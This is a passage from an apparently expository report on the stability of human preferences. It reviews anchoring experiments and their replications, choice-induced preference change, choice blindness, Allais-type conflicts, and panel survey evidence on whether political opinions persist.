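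After pricing the longer sounds, students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. Their rankings had no significant relation to their anchors. However, anchors did have an effect in a further experiment that used no money. People chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. So the anchor can change the rate at which people trade one unpleasant thing for another, much as the method of asking changed the rate at which people traded a bigger prize for a better chance.

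Ariely and colleagues see the same pattern in surveys about the environment. In one study, people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. Answers depend much more on the size of the benefit when the same person values both the small and the large version. This suggests that survey answers can look consistent simply because the survey lets people compare the two versions.

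### How large the effect is

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment with products three times at UCLA, with about 80 students each time, asking for selling prices twice and buying prices once. In the original experiment, the correlation between a student's anchor and their price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. At UCLA, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. Only two of the eighteen UCLA correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

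The UCLA experiments took place in a laboratory instead of the original classroom and used some different products. The anchor came from a computer's random numbers instead of social security numbers because some students in a pilot had worried about privacy. A social security number may also seem less random than it is. In an earlier study that Fudenberg and colleagues cite, a third of the participants thought that theirs was informative.

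Fudenberg and colleagues also tried six simple lotteries and found no anchoring. They suggest that people are more familiar with lotteries. But the previous section described people who chose safe bets while greatly overpricing risky ones, so familiarity can't be giving people settled prices for bets in general. Simplicity seems a better explanation, and they raise it too. When a bet's expected value is easy to calculate, people don't need to start from an arbitrary number such as their social security number. On average, students priced an even chance of $100 at $47 and a one-in-four chance at $28, close to the expected values of $50 and $25.

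Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) replicated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*. The group that had considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than the group that had considered 10 cents, compared with 50% more in the original, and the difference was not significant. The difference disappeared when they stopped capping answers above a euro, as the original had capped answers above a dollar. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71, compared with about 0.94 in the original.

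Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected to calling this a failure to replicate, and they have a good case. The interval includes both no effect and a fairly large one. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents can hide a large percentage difference. The Bologna result therefore shouldn't change anyone's view much. The UCLA results are more damaging, because they come from three experiments in which prices had plenty of room to move.

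The best overall estimate comes from *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices. It found a moderate correlation between anchor and price, smaller than in the early studies. "Moderate" conventionally means about 0.3. At that size, the anchor would account for 9% of the variation in people's prices, and people with above-median anchors would ask or offer about half a standard deviation more than everyone else.

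The effect probably varies a lot around that average from one setting to another. If the true correlation at UCLA had been 0.3, a sample of 80 would have detected it about 85% of the time, and Fudenberg and colleagues would have seen around fifteen significant results instead of two. So an arbitrary number can move a valuation substantially in some settings and hardly at all in others, which is a weaker claim than the MBA students' threefold differences suggested.

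Concerns about data are another reason to rely on the later studies. In 2026, a journal retracted a different paper that Ariely had co-written, on deadlines and procrastination, after outside researchers found signs of data tampering, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged serious anomalies in that paper's data and wrote that his records could not settle the questions about them. This is not evidence against the anchoring experiments, which had different co-authors. But Maniadis and colleagues report that the data from the first noise experiment no longer exist, so nobody can check them. Simonsohn and colleagues found that the original results did not look like the product of selective reporting, but their test isn't designed to detect altered data.

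### Whether practice brings out a preference

An economist can accept all of this and still think that people have preferences, because the students were new to pricing screams and novices make mistakes. According to Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, practice, feedback and incentives should correct these mistakes. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott adds a later stage, in which people also take into account that others are choosing rationally.

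The noise experiments met several of Plott's conditions, since people received real payments and heard the sounds they had agreed to hear. Over nine rounds, all groups lowered their prices somewhat, but the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups did not narrow detectably. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not remove the effect. Plott could fairly reply that nine rounds in under half an hour is not much practice.

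In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the effect of an arbitrary starting price persisted in a market, where people can learn from one another. Fifty-three students, in groups of six to eight, bid the payment they would accept for listening to sounds, and the three lowest bidders got the work. The experimenter wrote every bid on a board. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but groups that had started from 10 cents did not converge with groups that had started from a dollar. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. The students had learned from the bids of others who had seen the same starting price.

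Surveys about public goods give Plott better support. In *Learning Design Contingent Valuation*, Ian Bateman and colleagues (2008) asked people whether they would pay one amount, then whether they would pay another. Answers to the second question usually depend on the first amount, which looks like anchoring, but this dependence faded when people went through several rounds of such questions. Bateman and colleagues concluded that the answers fitted neither ready-made preferences nor coherent arbitrariness, and that people were learning their preferences through repetition. But people may also have been learning how to answer paired price questions. Someone who stops seeing the second price as haggling gives steadier answers without learning anything new about the good.

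Experience outside the laboratory also seems to matter. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2024), in *It's education, not gender*, asked people what they would charge to do a work task. Those with less education and less labour market experience were more influenced by the anchor. We would expect this if people discover their preferences through experience, but experienced workers also know the going rate, so their answers may reflect knowledge of the market rather than a settled preference.

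### What kind of practice helps

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied which part of experience makes people's preferences stable. They gave 84 students twenty initial encounters with unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, duration and pay. Some students only read descriptions, some also heard the noises, and others chose between two noises and heard the one they picked. Some of those who chose had hard choices, such as between a quiet noise and a better-paid loud one. The rest had easy choices between two noises that differed only in pay. Everyone then made 45 hard choices and finally divided 100 points among ten noises to show how much they liked each.

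Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever someone chose a noise and later scored it below the alternative. They conclude that hard choices produced the most stable preferences, which is a generous reading because the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups they set out to compare. The groups that had not begun with hard choices became more consistent over the 45 choices, while the hard-choice group showed no significant trend, perhaps because its members had already done their learning. The result for confidence was clearer, with students who had started with easy choices feeling surer of their preferences than those who had started with hard ones, although they were no more consistent.

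In a further study, 39 students made twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. The students contradicted these ratings in 60% of their first six choices and 49% of their last six. Picking at random would have produced contradictions about 67% of the time, so the students began close to chance. Meanwhile, they became steadily more certain of how much price, capacity and power mattered to them.

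The final ratings are also a flawed standard, because the last choices came just before them and the first choices well before. Violations would have fallen in the same way if the students' tastes had only drifted, or if the students had remembered their recent choices and rated the ovens to match.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, avoid this problem by looking for consistency within each round. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same fifteen menus of two to four lotteries in each of five rounds, without telling them how their choices turned out. People could also decline to choose, at a small expected cost, so nobody had to invent a preference. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice the share in the first round. About 40% also obeyed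 the stricter rules of expected utility theory, which govern how a person should weigh chances against prizes, and this share had nearly doubled too.

Memory alone can't produce this improvement. Suppose that in the first round a man picks lottery A over B, B over C, and C over A. If he remembers and repeats those answers, he will be just as inconsistent in the last round. To become consistent, he has to change at least one of them. People who became more consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't, which suggests that they were reasoning about their choices.

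They could still have made up a rule rather than discovered a preference. If the man gets tired of the menus and decides always to take the safest lottery, his choices will fit a ranking perfectly, whether or not he cared about safety when he came in. Dohmen and Gerasimou also found that about half of the people who were consistent throughout were indifferent between at least two of the lotteries, so some switching between rounds doesn't mean that people have failed to discover their preferences.

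### Found or remembered

Ariely and colleagues point out that anyone who remembered all their past choices and made every new choice consistent with them would look perfectly rational, however arbitrary the first choice had been. A valuation that settles with practice is therefore weak evidence that a person has found out what they want. A high retest correlation doesn't strengthen that evidence, because a remembered anchor raises the correlation just as the wording did in the layover example.

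The simplest way to tell discovery from memory is to apply the earlier convergence test and check whether the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups closes. By this test, Bateman's surveys support discovery and the noise experiments support memory, at least over nine rounds.

Another approach is to ask a question for which the old answer is useless. Someone who has been naming prices in cents could trade minutes of noise against minutes of a dull chore. If practice has taught him how much he minds the noise, his new answers should be steady from the start and not depend on the anchor he saw earlier. If he has only learned to say "about 60 cents", the practice won't help him here. The ranking of annoyances came close to this test, and the anchor had no detectable effect on it. But there was no comparison group that had skipped the pricing, so the ranking can't show whether practice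 taught people anything.

Researchers could also let some people experience the good repeatedly without pricing it, so that they have no early answer to repeat. If their first prices are as steady as those of people who have been pricing all along, then experience steadies prices. If their first prices are as scattered and as easy to anchor as a novice's, then the steadiness comes from the act of answering. Hoeffler and Ariely's students who heard twenty noises without choosing between them are a rough version of such a group, though they did not have to name prices and nobody tried to anchor them.

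### Preferences that wait for an option

In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Itamar Simonson argues that people have some inherent preferences, which can lie dormant until an experience brings them out. A shopper may have no idea from the label whether she would like a medium pillow, and her answer in a survey would depend on whether the other options were soft or firm. After a night on one, she may know at once. On this view, the survey failed because she had only the label to judge by.

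The anchoring experiments partly fit Simonson's view. He thinks many demonstrations of constructed preferences depend on how badly people judge absolute values, and pricing a scream is a very unfamiliar judgment of that kind. People did much better at comparing. But almost anybody would get most of those comparisons right, since more noise is worse than less and a highly rated wine is probably better than a poorly rated one. We learn little about a person's particular preferences from orderly answers to such questions.

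James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied in *Preference Construction and Preference Stability* (2008) that dormant preferences are hard to test, because we infer whether a shopper had a dormant taste for the pillow from whether she loves it. They thought it more productive to study what makes preferences stable. *The Synthesis of Preference*, another reply, treats choices as combining lasting tastes with the effects of context. That is surely right, but it leaves open how much each contributes.

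There is also some evidence that the right experience doesn't always reveal a preference. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If these people had a dormant preference, it's hard to see what else would bring it out.

The only way to answer Bettman and his colleagues' objection is to predict who will like what before they try it. Hoeffler and Ariely mention beer, which most people dislike at first and many come to prefer bitter. They regard this as a change of taste, but Simonson could say the taste was there all along and only emerged later. If nearly everyone who drinks enough beer comes to like bitterness, the drinking is probably creating the taste. If only some people come to like it, and a measurement made before their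 first sip can predict which ones, then something about their taste was already there to discover.

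## What people do when their own answer is put back in front of them

If people keep their valuations steady partly by remembering their earlier answers, then what they believe they answered should affect their next answer. Psychologists have tested this by showing some people the choice they had just made, others a false version of it, and others two of their own answers that conflict.

### Liking what one has chosen

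In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of goods, let them choose between two they had rated about the same, and then asked them to rate the goods again. Ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected one fell. For fifty years, psychologists took this "spreading" of the ratings as evidence that choosing changes what people like. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who has just turned down a poster she liked can feel better by deciding she never liked it much.

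Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking for any poster is either 6 or 8 out of 10, with equal probability, and each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or too low. She rates posters A and B at 7. Each could be a 6 she overrated or an 8 she underrated, so there are four equally likely cases. She then picks the poster she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally.

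| Her true liking | Average second rating of the chosen poster | Average second rating of the rejected poster |
|---|---|---|
| A is 8, B is 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A is 8, B is 6 | 8 | 6 |
| A is 6, B is 8 | 8 | 6 |
| A is 6, B is 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of the four cases | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Both posters started at 7, so a researcher would record a spread of one point even though the woman's tastes never changed. Her choice only showed which poster she had underrated the first time. The spread would be the same if she chose after giving the second rating. It would shrink to half a point if, when she liked one poster more, she picked it only three times out of four, and to zero if she always picked at random.

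Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment with four-year-olds. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom (2007) took three stickers that a child had rated equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected one against the third. Children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, compared with 53% when they had not made a first choice. Children with fixed tastes would also take it about a third of the time, because a child who picks A over B probably ranks the three as ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C in only one of those orders. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that rejecting a sticker made children like it less.

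Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The simulation reproduced the finer patterns that psychologists had attributed to dissonance. The gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected items widened more after hard choices than after easy ones. When both items were attractive, most of the widening came from a drop in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's rating.

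Chen and Risen also stated their objection as a general theorem. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although a version of it can be recovered. This error matters less than whether the problem occurs with real people, which Chen and Risen tested directly.

Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. The two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 places among those who had not yet chosen, a difference that could easily be chance. Chen and Risen then analysed the same data in Brehm's way, leaving out the early choosers who had picked the 9th print but keeping everyone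 in the comparison group. This produced a statistically significant "effect" of choosing.

In the second experiment, 100 students knew that they would take home the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for students who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who hadn't, so about half of it had nothing to do with having chosen. Choosing may have caused the other half, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06).

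In Chen and Risen's first experiment, 40 students ranked the prints twice before choosing between two of them. Nine had swapped the order of those two between rankings, and eight of the nine chose the print they now ranked higher. Of the 31 who had kept the order, 28 chose the print they ranked higher. These counts don't support Chen and Risen's view that the movement before the choice came from errors in the first ranking, or that this ranking still helped to predict choices once the second was known. If the swaps had been slips, the students who swapped should have followed their latest ranking less often than the others. They followed it about as often, as they would if their tastes had really shifted. Nine people are too few to settle the matter, but the objection to Brehm's design holds either way, because a later choice can't have caused an earlier shift.

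### How much of the effect survives

Researchers have since measured the effect of choosing with designs that remove or subtract this artefact. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense, so the choices could not reflect a preference. Even so, people later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. When a computer picked instead, the ratings didn't change.

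Izuma and Murayama pooled four controlled experiments and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier pooling of studies that mostly lacked such controls. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 controlled studies of 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49 and no evidence of publication bias. An effect of 0.40 means that the average chooser's ratings spread further than those of about two-thirds of people who haven't chosen.

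Choosing something does seem to change how much people like it, but by less than psychologists used to think, and perhaps not for every kind of option. *Does choice change preferences* reports a large preregistered experiment in which people's first choices between money lotteries were designed to carry no information about their preferences. It found no sign that people later favoured what they had chosen. Perhaps people can find new merits in a poster more easily than in a lottery whose odds and prize are stated.

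Most of these experiments also use items that people already like about equally. A small influence can decide between two such items without affecting any larger aim, and it's unclear how long that influence lasts. When Sharot and colleagues tested people again after three years, they did not report a significant difference from the control condition, as Izuma and Murayama note.

### Weights that shift while people are deciding

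According to dissonance theory, preferences change after a person commits to a choice. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for changes before that commitment. They asked 80 students how desirable they found various job features, and how much weight they would give each, before mentioning any particular job. A few minutes later, the students read job offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, with slightly below-average pay and little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $1,400 more and gave more holiday, but its staff worked in cubicles and the commute took 40 minutes.

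Half the students also read that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one. The other half read the reverse. Location decided most of the choices: 92% took Splendor when it had the good location, and 28% when it had the bad one. Students who took Splendor then rated private offices and short commutes more favourably than they had at the start and said both mattered more, while those who took Bonnie's Best moved the other way. A fun location is no reason to mind cubicles more, so a reason for wanting the job seems to have affected how students judged its other features.

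Simon and colleagues explain this as constraint satisfaction, a process in which judgments adjust to one another until they fit together. A student who starts to lean towards Splendor comes to value private offices more, which makes her lean further towards Splendor, until the choice feels easy. If that is right, the shift should begin before she commits to a choice.

In a second experiment, another 80 students were told to put off deciding because one of the two companies might be bought out and stop hiring. They rated the features while they waited, before anyone asked their leaning. On a scale from −1 to 1, where lower numbers favour Bonnie's Best, the students who later chose it moved from −0.07 to −0.22 while waiting and to −0.27 after deciding. Those who later chose Splendor barely moved while waiting, from 0.06 to 0.07, and reached only 0.11 after deciding. The experiment's evidence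 that preferences shift before commitment therefore comes only from the students who chose Bonnie's Best.

Chen and Risen's objection also applies here, because Simon and colleagues sorted students by the job they chose. A student who had underrated short commutes at the start would be more likely to choose Splendor and to rate short commutes higher the next time. The objection is weaker for the first experiment, because the location was random and most students chose the job it favored. Comparing students by the location they had read about, regardless of their choice, would have removed the problem.

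In a follow-up experiment reported in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate the features again a week after choosing. The students' desirability ratings had returned to about where they started. With 82 students and a second pair of jobs, the ratings returned to baseline within 10 to 15 minutes in three of four groups; the exception was again the people who chose Bonnie's Best. If the choice had merely exposed errors in the first ratings, the later ratings should have stayed apart, like the two posters in the table. A passing mood could still produce this pattern if it affected both the choice and the ratings made just after it.

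The weights did not recover as fully. In the one-week experiment, students lowered their average importance rating for features that counted against their choice from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8, and a week later it was still only 4.75. With so few students, this could be chance, but the evidence for a full recovery is still better for how much people like a feature than for how much they think it matters.

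The students' choices generally agreed with their first ratings, and the shift strengthened an existing preference without reversing it. The moment of decision is therefore a poor time to ask people what they want. A woman who has just accepted a job with a short commute may say that commuting matters enormously to her. Someone who used that answer to find her next job would give too much weight to the commute and too little to the salary.

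### Defending a choice one didn't make

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by lying to people about what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed people the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph. People pointed out the swap only 13% of the time, as Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) recount in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. When they didn't, they usually appeared to accept the wrong face as their own choice and explained why they preferred it.

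Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. In 2012, Hall and colleagues used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions, and many people went on to defend the opposite of what they had just marked. The following year, they reported that similar tricks could shift political attitudes and voting intentions. (Researchers have since tried the swap on people who rate AI responses.)

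In later experiments, people reportedly came to like the face they had been tricked into defending. This is stronger evidence than Brehm's that people's liking for something changes when they believe they chose it. The swapped photograph shows the face the person liked less, so a hidden preference for it can't explain why its rating rises.

People's silence is harder to interpret. They may have had no real preference between the faces, or forgotten which one they picked. They may also have noticed the swap and decided not to mention it, since that would mean telling the experimenter that he had made a mistake or was playing a trick.

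Grassi and colleagues had 41 people choose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer. In eight of the thirty trials, the screen then showed the picture they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. People objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick, showed everyone all thirty pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. People picked out 83% of the swaps they had not objected to earlier. The ten people who had never objected identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps.

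Nine of the ten participants who kept quiet said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who objected only some of the time said they had thought they pressed the wrong key. Eight of the ten who kept quiet also said they had made up reasons for the picture they were shown. The fact that someone gives reasons for a choice they didn't make is therefore poor evidence that they didn't notice the switch.

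Of the 41 people, 30 had mentioned the changed pictures before anyone explained the trick, which suggests they noticed the swaps at the time rather than working them out when they saw the pairs again. The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. They widened after swaps whether or not the person objected, but surprise can be unconscious, so this is weaker evidence than what people said.

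Memory played a larger part in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces. They objected to 60% of the swaps and later identified only 29% of the ones they had let pass. They may have noticed some of the other 71% and forgotten them, because they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had objected to out loud. They noticed roughly half of the swaps they let pass, assuming that they were as likely to remember a swap they noticed silently as one they objected to, and that they picked unnoticed swaps as often as they wrongly picked unswapped pairs. By the same calculation, people shown the colour photographs noticed nearly all of the swaps they let pass.

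People are also less likely to object to a swap when their preference is weak. In both experiments, they objected more often when they had been confident in their choice, and they objected to fewer face swaps when the two faces were similarly attractive. One participant said that two photographs looked similar but the one on the screen looked "more vivid". She later identified the pair as swapped, so she may have known that it wasn't her choice and not minded.

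These experiments probably overstate how often people noticed the swaps in the original ones. A computer error is easier to suspect than a conjuring trick, and eight swaps give people more chances to notice than a few do. On the first swap, only 10 of the 41 people who saw colour photographs objected, although 31 later identified it. Still, the original 13% doesn't measure how often people know what they chose.

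### Whether the false answer lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) covertly reversed some of people's answers to political questions and asked for their views again a week later. The views had shifted towards the falsified answers, and the shift was larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for those answers. Politeness doesn't explain this shift, though it can explain why someone keeps quiet about a falsified answer.

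The students who chose between jobs had mostly returned to their old ratings after a week, so the arguments may have made the difference. Someone who has explained aloud why a tax should rise can remember her reasons, and some of them may be good. She might never have thought about the case for raising it before the trick made her argue for it.

She could also remember the false answer and repeat it, as people may do with an arbitrary first price. Asking about related policies would help to show whether she remembered the answer or was persuaded by it. If she was persuaded that the tax should rise, her views on how the government should use the money may have changed too, but they should not have changed if she only remembered a mark on a scale.

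### Showing people that their choices conflict

In the experiments described so far, people had only one earlier answer to be consistent with. When two answers conflict, a person who wants to be consistent has to give one up. The most studied conflict of this kind comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, a ticket drawn from a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
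|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bet B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Bet C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Bet D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because D's prize is five times as large and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. With the last column covered, the two problems are identical. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that outcomes which are the same whatever one chooses should not affect the choice, so a person should pick either A and C or B and D. Savage himself first picked A and D, but changed his mind after setting the bets out this way.

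Allais thought it was reasonable to choose both A and D. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing knows that she gave up the million. If she takes bet D instead and learns only that she won nothing, she can assume that bet C would probably have paid nothing either, since 89 of D's 90 losing tickets also lose under C. If she cares about that difference, winning nothing is worse in the first problem than in the second, and covering the last column hides something that matters to her.

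Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave people arguments for and against Savage's rule and let them choose again. Many who had broken the rule kept their choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. When someone's later choices between lotteries broke a rule she had endorsed, the researchers showed her the conflict and let her reconsider. Many people in this study, by contrast, changed their lottery choices to fit the rule.

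These results are compatible. Slovic and Tversky's participants were judging a rule that someone else had proposed, and they were given an argument against it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already said that they wanted to follow the rule, so a choice that broke it was a mistake by their own standards. People who side with Allais would not have endorsed the rule. The 2022 experiment is therefore good evidence that many violations are mistakes, but it doesn't show that someone who rejects the rule is making a mistake.

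How the experimenter invites people to revise also affects how much the revision can be trusted. Most of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their bets changed an answer only when pressed. Pointing out a conflict suggests that something is wrong, even when nobody says so. A revision is more trustworthy when the person could just as easily have dropped the rule or left the conflict alone.

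### Telling a correction from a new preference

A revision is most clearly a correction when the person can say what she got wrong and the error was about the options. If she read "19 hours" as "9 hours" and changes her mind about a flight once she sees the right figure, her objective is still the same.

Conflicts like Allais's are harder, because the two choices together break the rule but changing either one would fix the problem. A woman who picked A and D can satisfy Savage's rule by switching from D to C, which makes her cautious in both problems, or from A to B, which makes her bold in both. If she already had a settled attitude to risk, she should make the same switch however the experimenter presents the conflict. An experimenter could test this by asking half the participants to reconsider their first choice and the other half their second. If most people revise whichever choice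 he points to, their answers will be consistent afterwards, but he will have determined whether those answers are cautious or bold.

Kahneman's question about the lost theatre ticket came close to passing this kind of test, because people tended to settle on the same answer whichever version they saw first.

Choice blindness allows a similar check. Suppose two voters have the same views on a tax, and an experimenter secretly shifts one voter's answer upwards and the other's downwards. If both accept the altered answers and give good reasons for them, the experiment has created two different preferences from the same starting point. If one voter drifts back within a week and the other doesn't, the answer the second voter kept may be closer to what she thought all along.

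Even a created preference can become the person's own. A man might rate two posters equally in a shop, pick one almost at random, come to like it, and keep it on his wall for ten years. He would be right to object if someone then replaced it with the other. A researcher could not predict his objection from his original ratings, or tell from what he likes now that he could have been just as happy with the other poster.

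## Asking the same people again after months or years

Most of the experiments so far ended within an hour, or at most a week or two. Panel surveys put the same questions to the same people months or years apart, so they are better at showing whether an aim lasts. But researchers can't control what happens to people in between, so a changed answer may reflect an illness, a new baby or an election as easily as a mistake in filling in the survey.

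### Opinions that behave like coin tosses

The political scientist Philip Converse published the best-known analysis of such a panel in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans about the same policies in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. We would see the same 65% if only 30% of people held a view and never changed sides, while the other 70% tossed a coin each time, because half of that 70% would take the same side twice by chance.

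Converse also noticed that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlation should have been lower than the two-year one. He concluded that some people had firm opinions and the rest had no view and answered more or less at random. These non-attitudes, mentioned at the start of the report, were less common on questions about jobs and race than on foreign aid.

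In 1975, Christopher Achen replied that vague questions could produce the same figures even if everyone had a fixed opinion. For instance, if the correlation between every pair of interviews is 0.40, the three-occasion calculation from the first section gives a reliability of 0.40 and a correlation of 1.00 between the stable parts. These results fit both Achen's reading, in which everyone has a perfectly steady opinion and random error makes up 60% of the variation in answers, and Converse's, in which 40% of people have a perfectly steady opinion and 60% have none.

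### What asking several questions adds

If people's answers change because the questions are poor, averaging answers to many questions should give a steadier measure. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad topic and found that these averages were much steadier than single answers. They concluded that most citizens do hold stable opinions, at least about broad areas of policy.

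Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, reproduced this gain before disputing what it means. They used data from 475 Americans who answered four economic questions in both 1972 and 1976. The questions were about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance and aid to minority groups. Answers to a single question had an average correlation of 0.43 between the two years. Averages of two, three and four questions had correlations of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.61.

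That is less than we would expect if the questions were four noisy readings of one fixed opinion. Averaging k such readings, each with reliability r, gives a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.43 and four questions, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.75, well above 0.61. Either people's opinions changed in those four years or the four questions weren't measuring the same thing. For example, someone can want government health insurance and still oppose higher taxes on the rich.

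Averaging also removes more than the faults of the questions. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people carry around conflicting considerations about most policies and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A woman who has just paid a hospital bill may favour government health insurance, and oppose it a month later after looking at her payslip. Over several questions these influences partly cancel, just as misread words do. Freeder and colleagues write person i's measured opinion as

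$$y_i = \hat{y}_i + u_i + v_i + p_i w_i$$

where ŷ is the true opinion, u is measurement error, and v comes from which considerations happened to come to mind. The last term, w, is the extra randomness in the answers of people who don't know where the parties stand, so p is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. Averaging shrinks all three kinds of noise, so a steadier average doesn't tell us which kind was there.

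The average of this woman's answers may correctly place her a little left of centre on economics, even if her answer about health insurance depends on the day. A government deciding whether to introduce health insurance would need a reliable answer to that particular question.

### Knowing where the parties stand

One way to tell bad questions from absent opinions is to compare people who follow politics with people who don't. Vague questions should make both groups' answers unstable, whereas a lack of opinions should mostly affect the second group. Earlier researchers had tried this with tests of general political knowledge and found mixed results. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation for the four-question average was 0.57 among the least knowledgeable fifth of people and 0.67 among the most knowledgeable, a difference small enough to be consistent with Achen's view that the questions were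 at fault.

Freeder and colleagues thought this was the wrong kind of knowledge to test. They instead tested whether a person could say which candidate or party was further left on each issue, and counted only people who answered correctly in both interviews.

| Issues on which the person placed the candidates or parties correctly | Share of people, 1972–76 | Correlation, 1972–76 | Average correlation, six comparisons |
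|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The 0.88 comes from a few dozen people, but larger British samples in the last column show a similar gap. Of 838 people interviewed in 1992 and 1997, 40% placed the parties correctly on all four issues, and their opinions in the two years correlated at 0.76. For the 10% who placed them correctly on none, the correlation was 0.23.

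Part of the gap could be the bathroom-scale problem from the first section, since people who know where the parties stand tend to hold more extreme opinions and therefore differ more from one another. Freeder and colleagues also checked how often people stayed on the same side of an issue, and those who knew the parties' positions were still more consistent. When they compared each person's answers across issues, the same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if she could place the parties on it than if she couldn't. General carelessness with surveys can't explain that difference, because a careless person would be careless about both issues.

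Combining more questions doesn't reveal a steady underlying opinion in everyone. Freeder and colleagues used 25 economic questions that 534 Americans had answered in 1992 and 1996. In the fifth of people with the least general political knowledge, the correlation between the two years rose from 0.22 for one question to 0.52 for all 25 combined. In the most knowledgeable fifth, it rose from 0.49 to 0.86. If all the questions measured one fixed opinion, the formula above would give 0.88 for the first group and 0.96 for the second. The most knowledgeable come fairly close to that, but the least knowledgeable don't, so they either have no single opinion about economics to measure or have one that changes over time.

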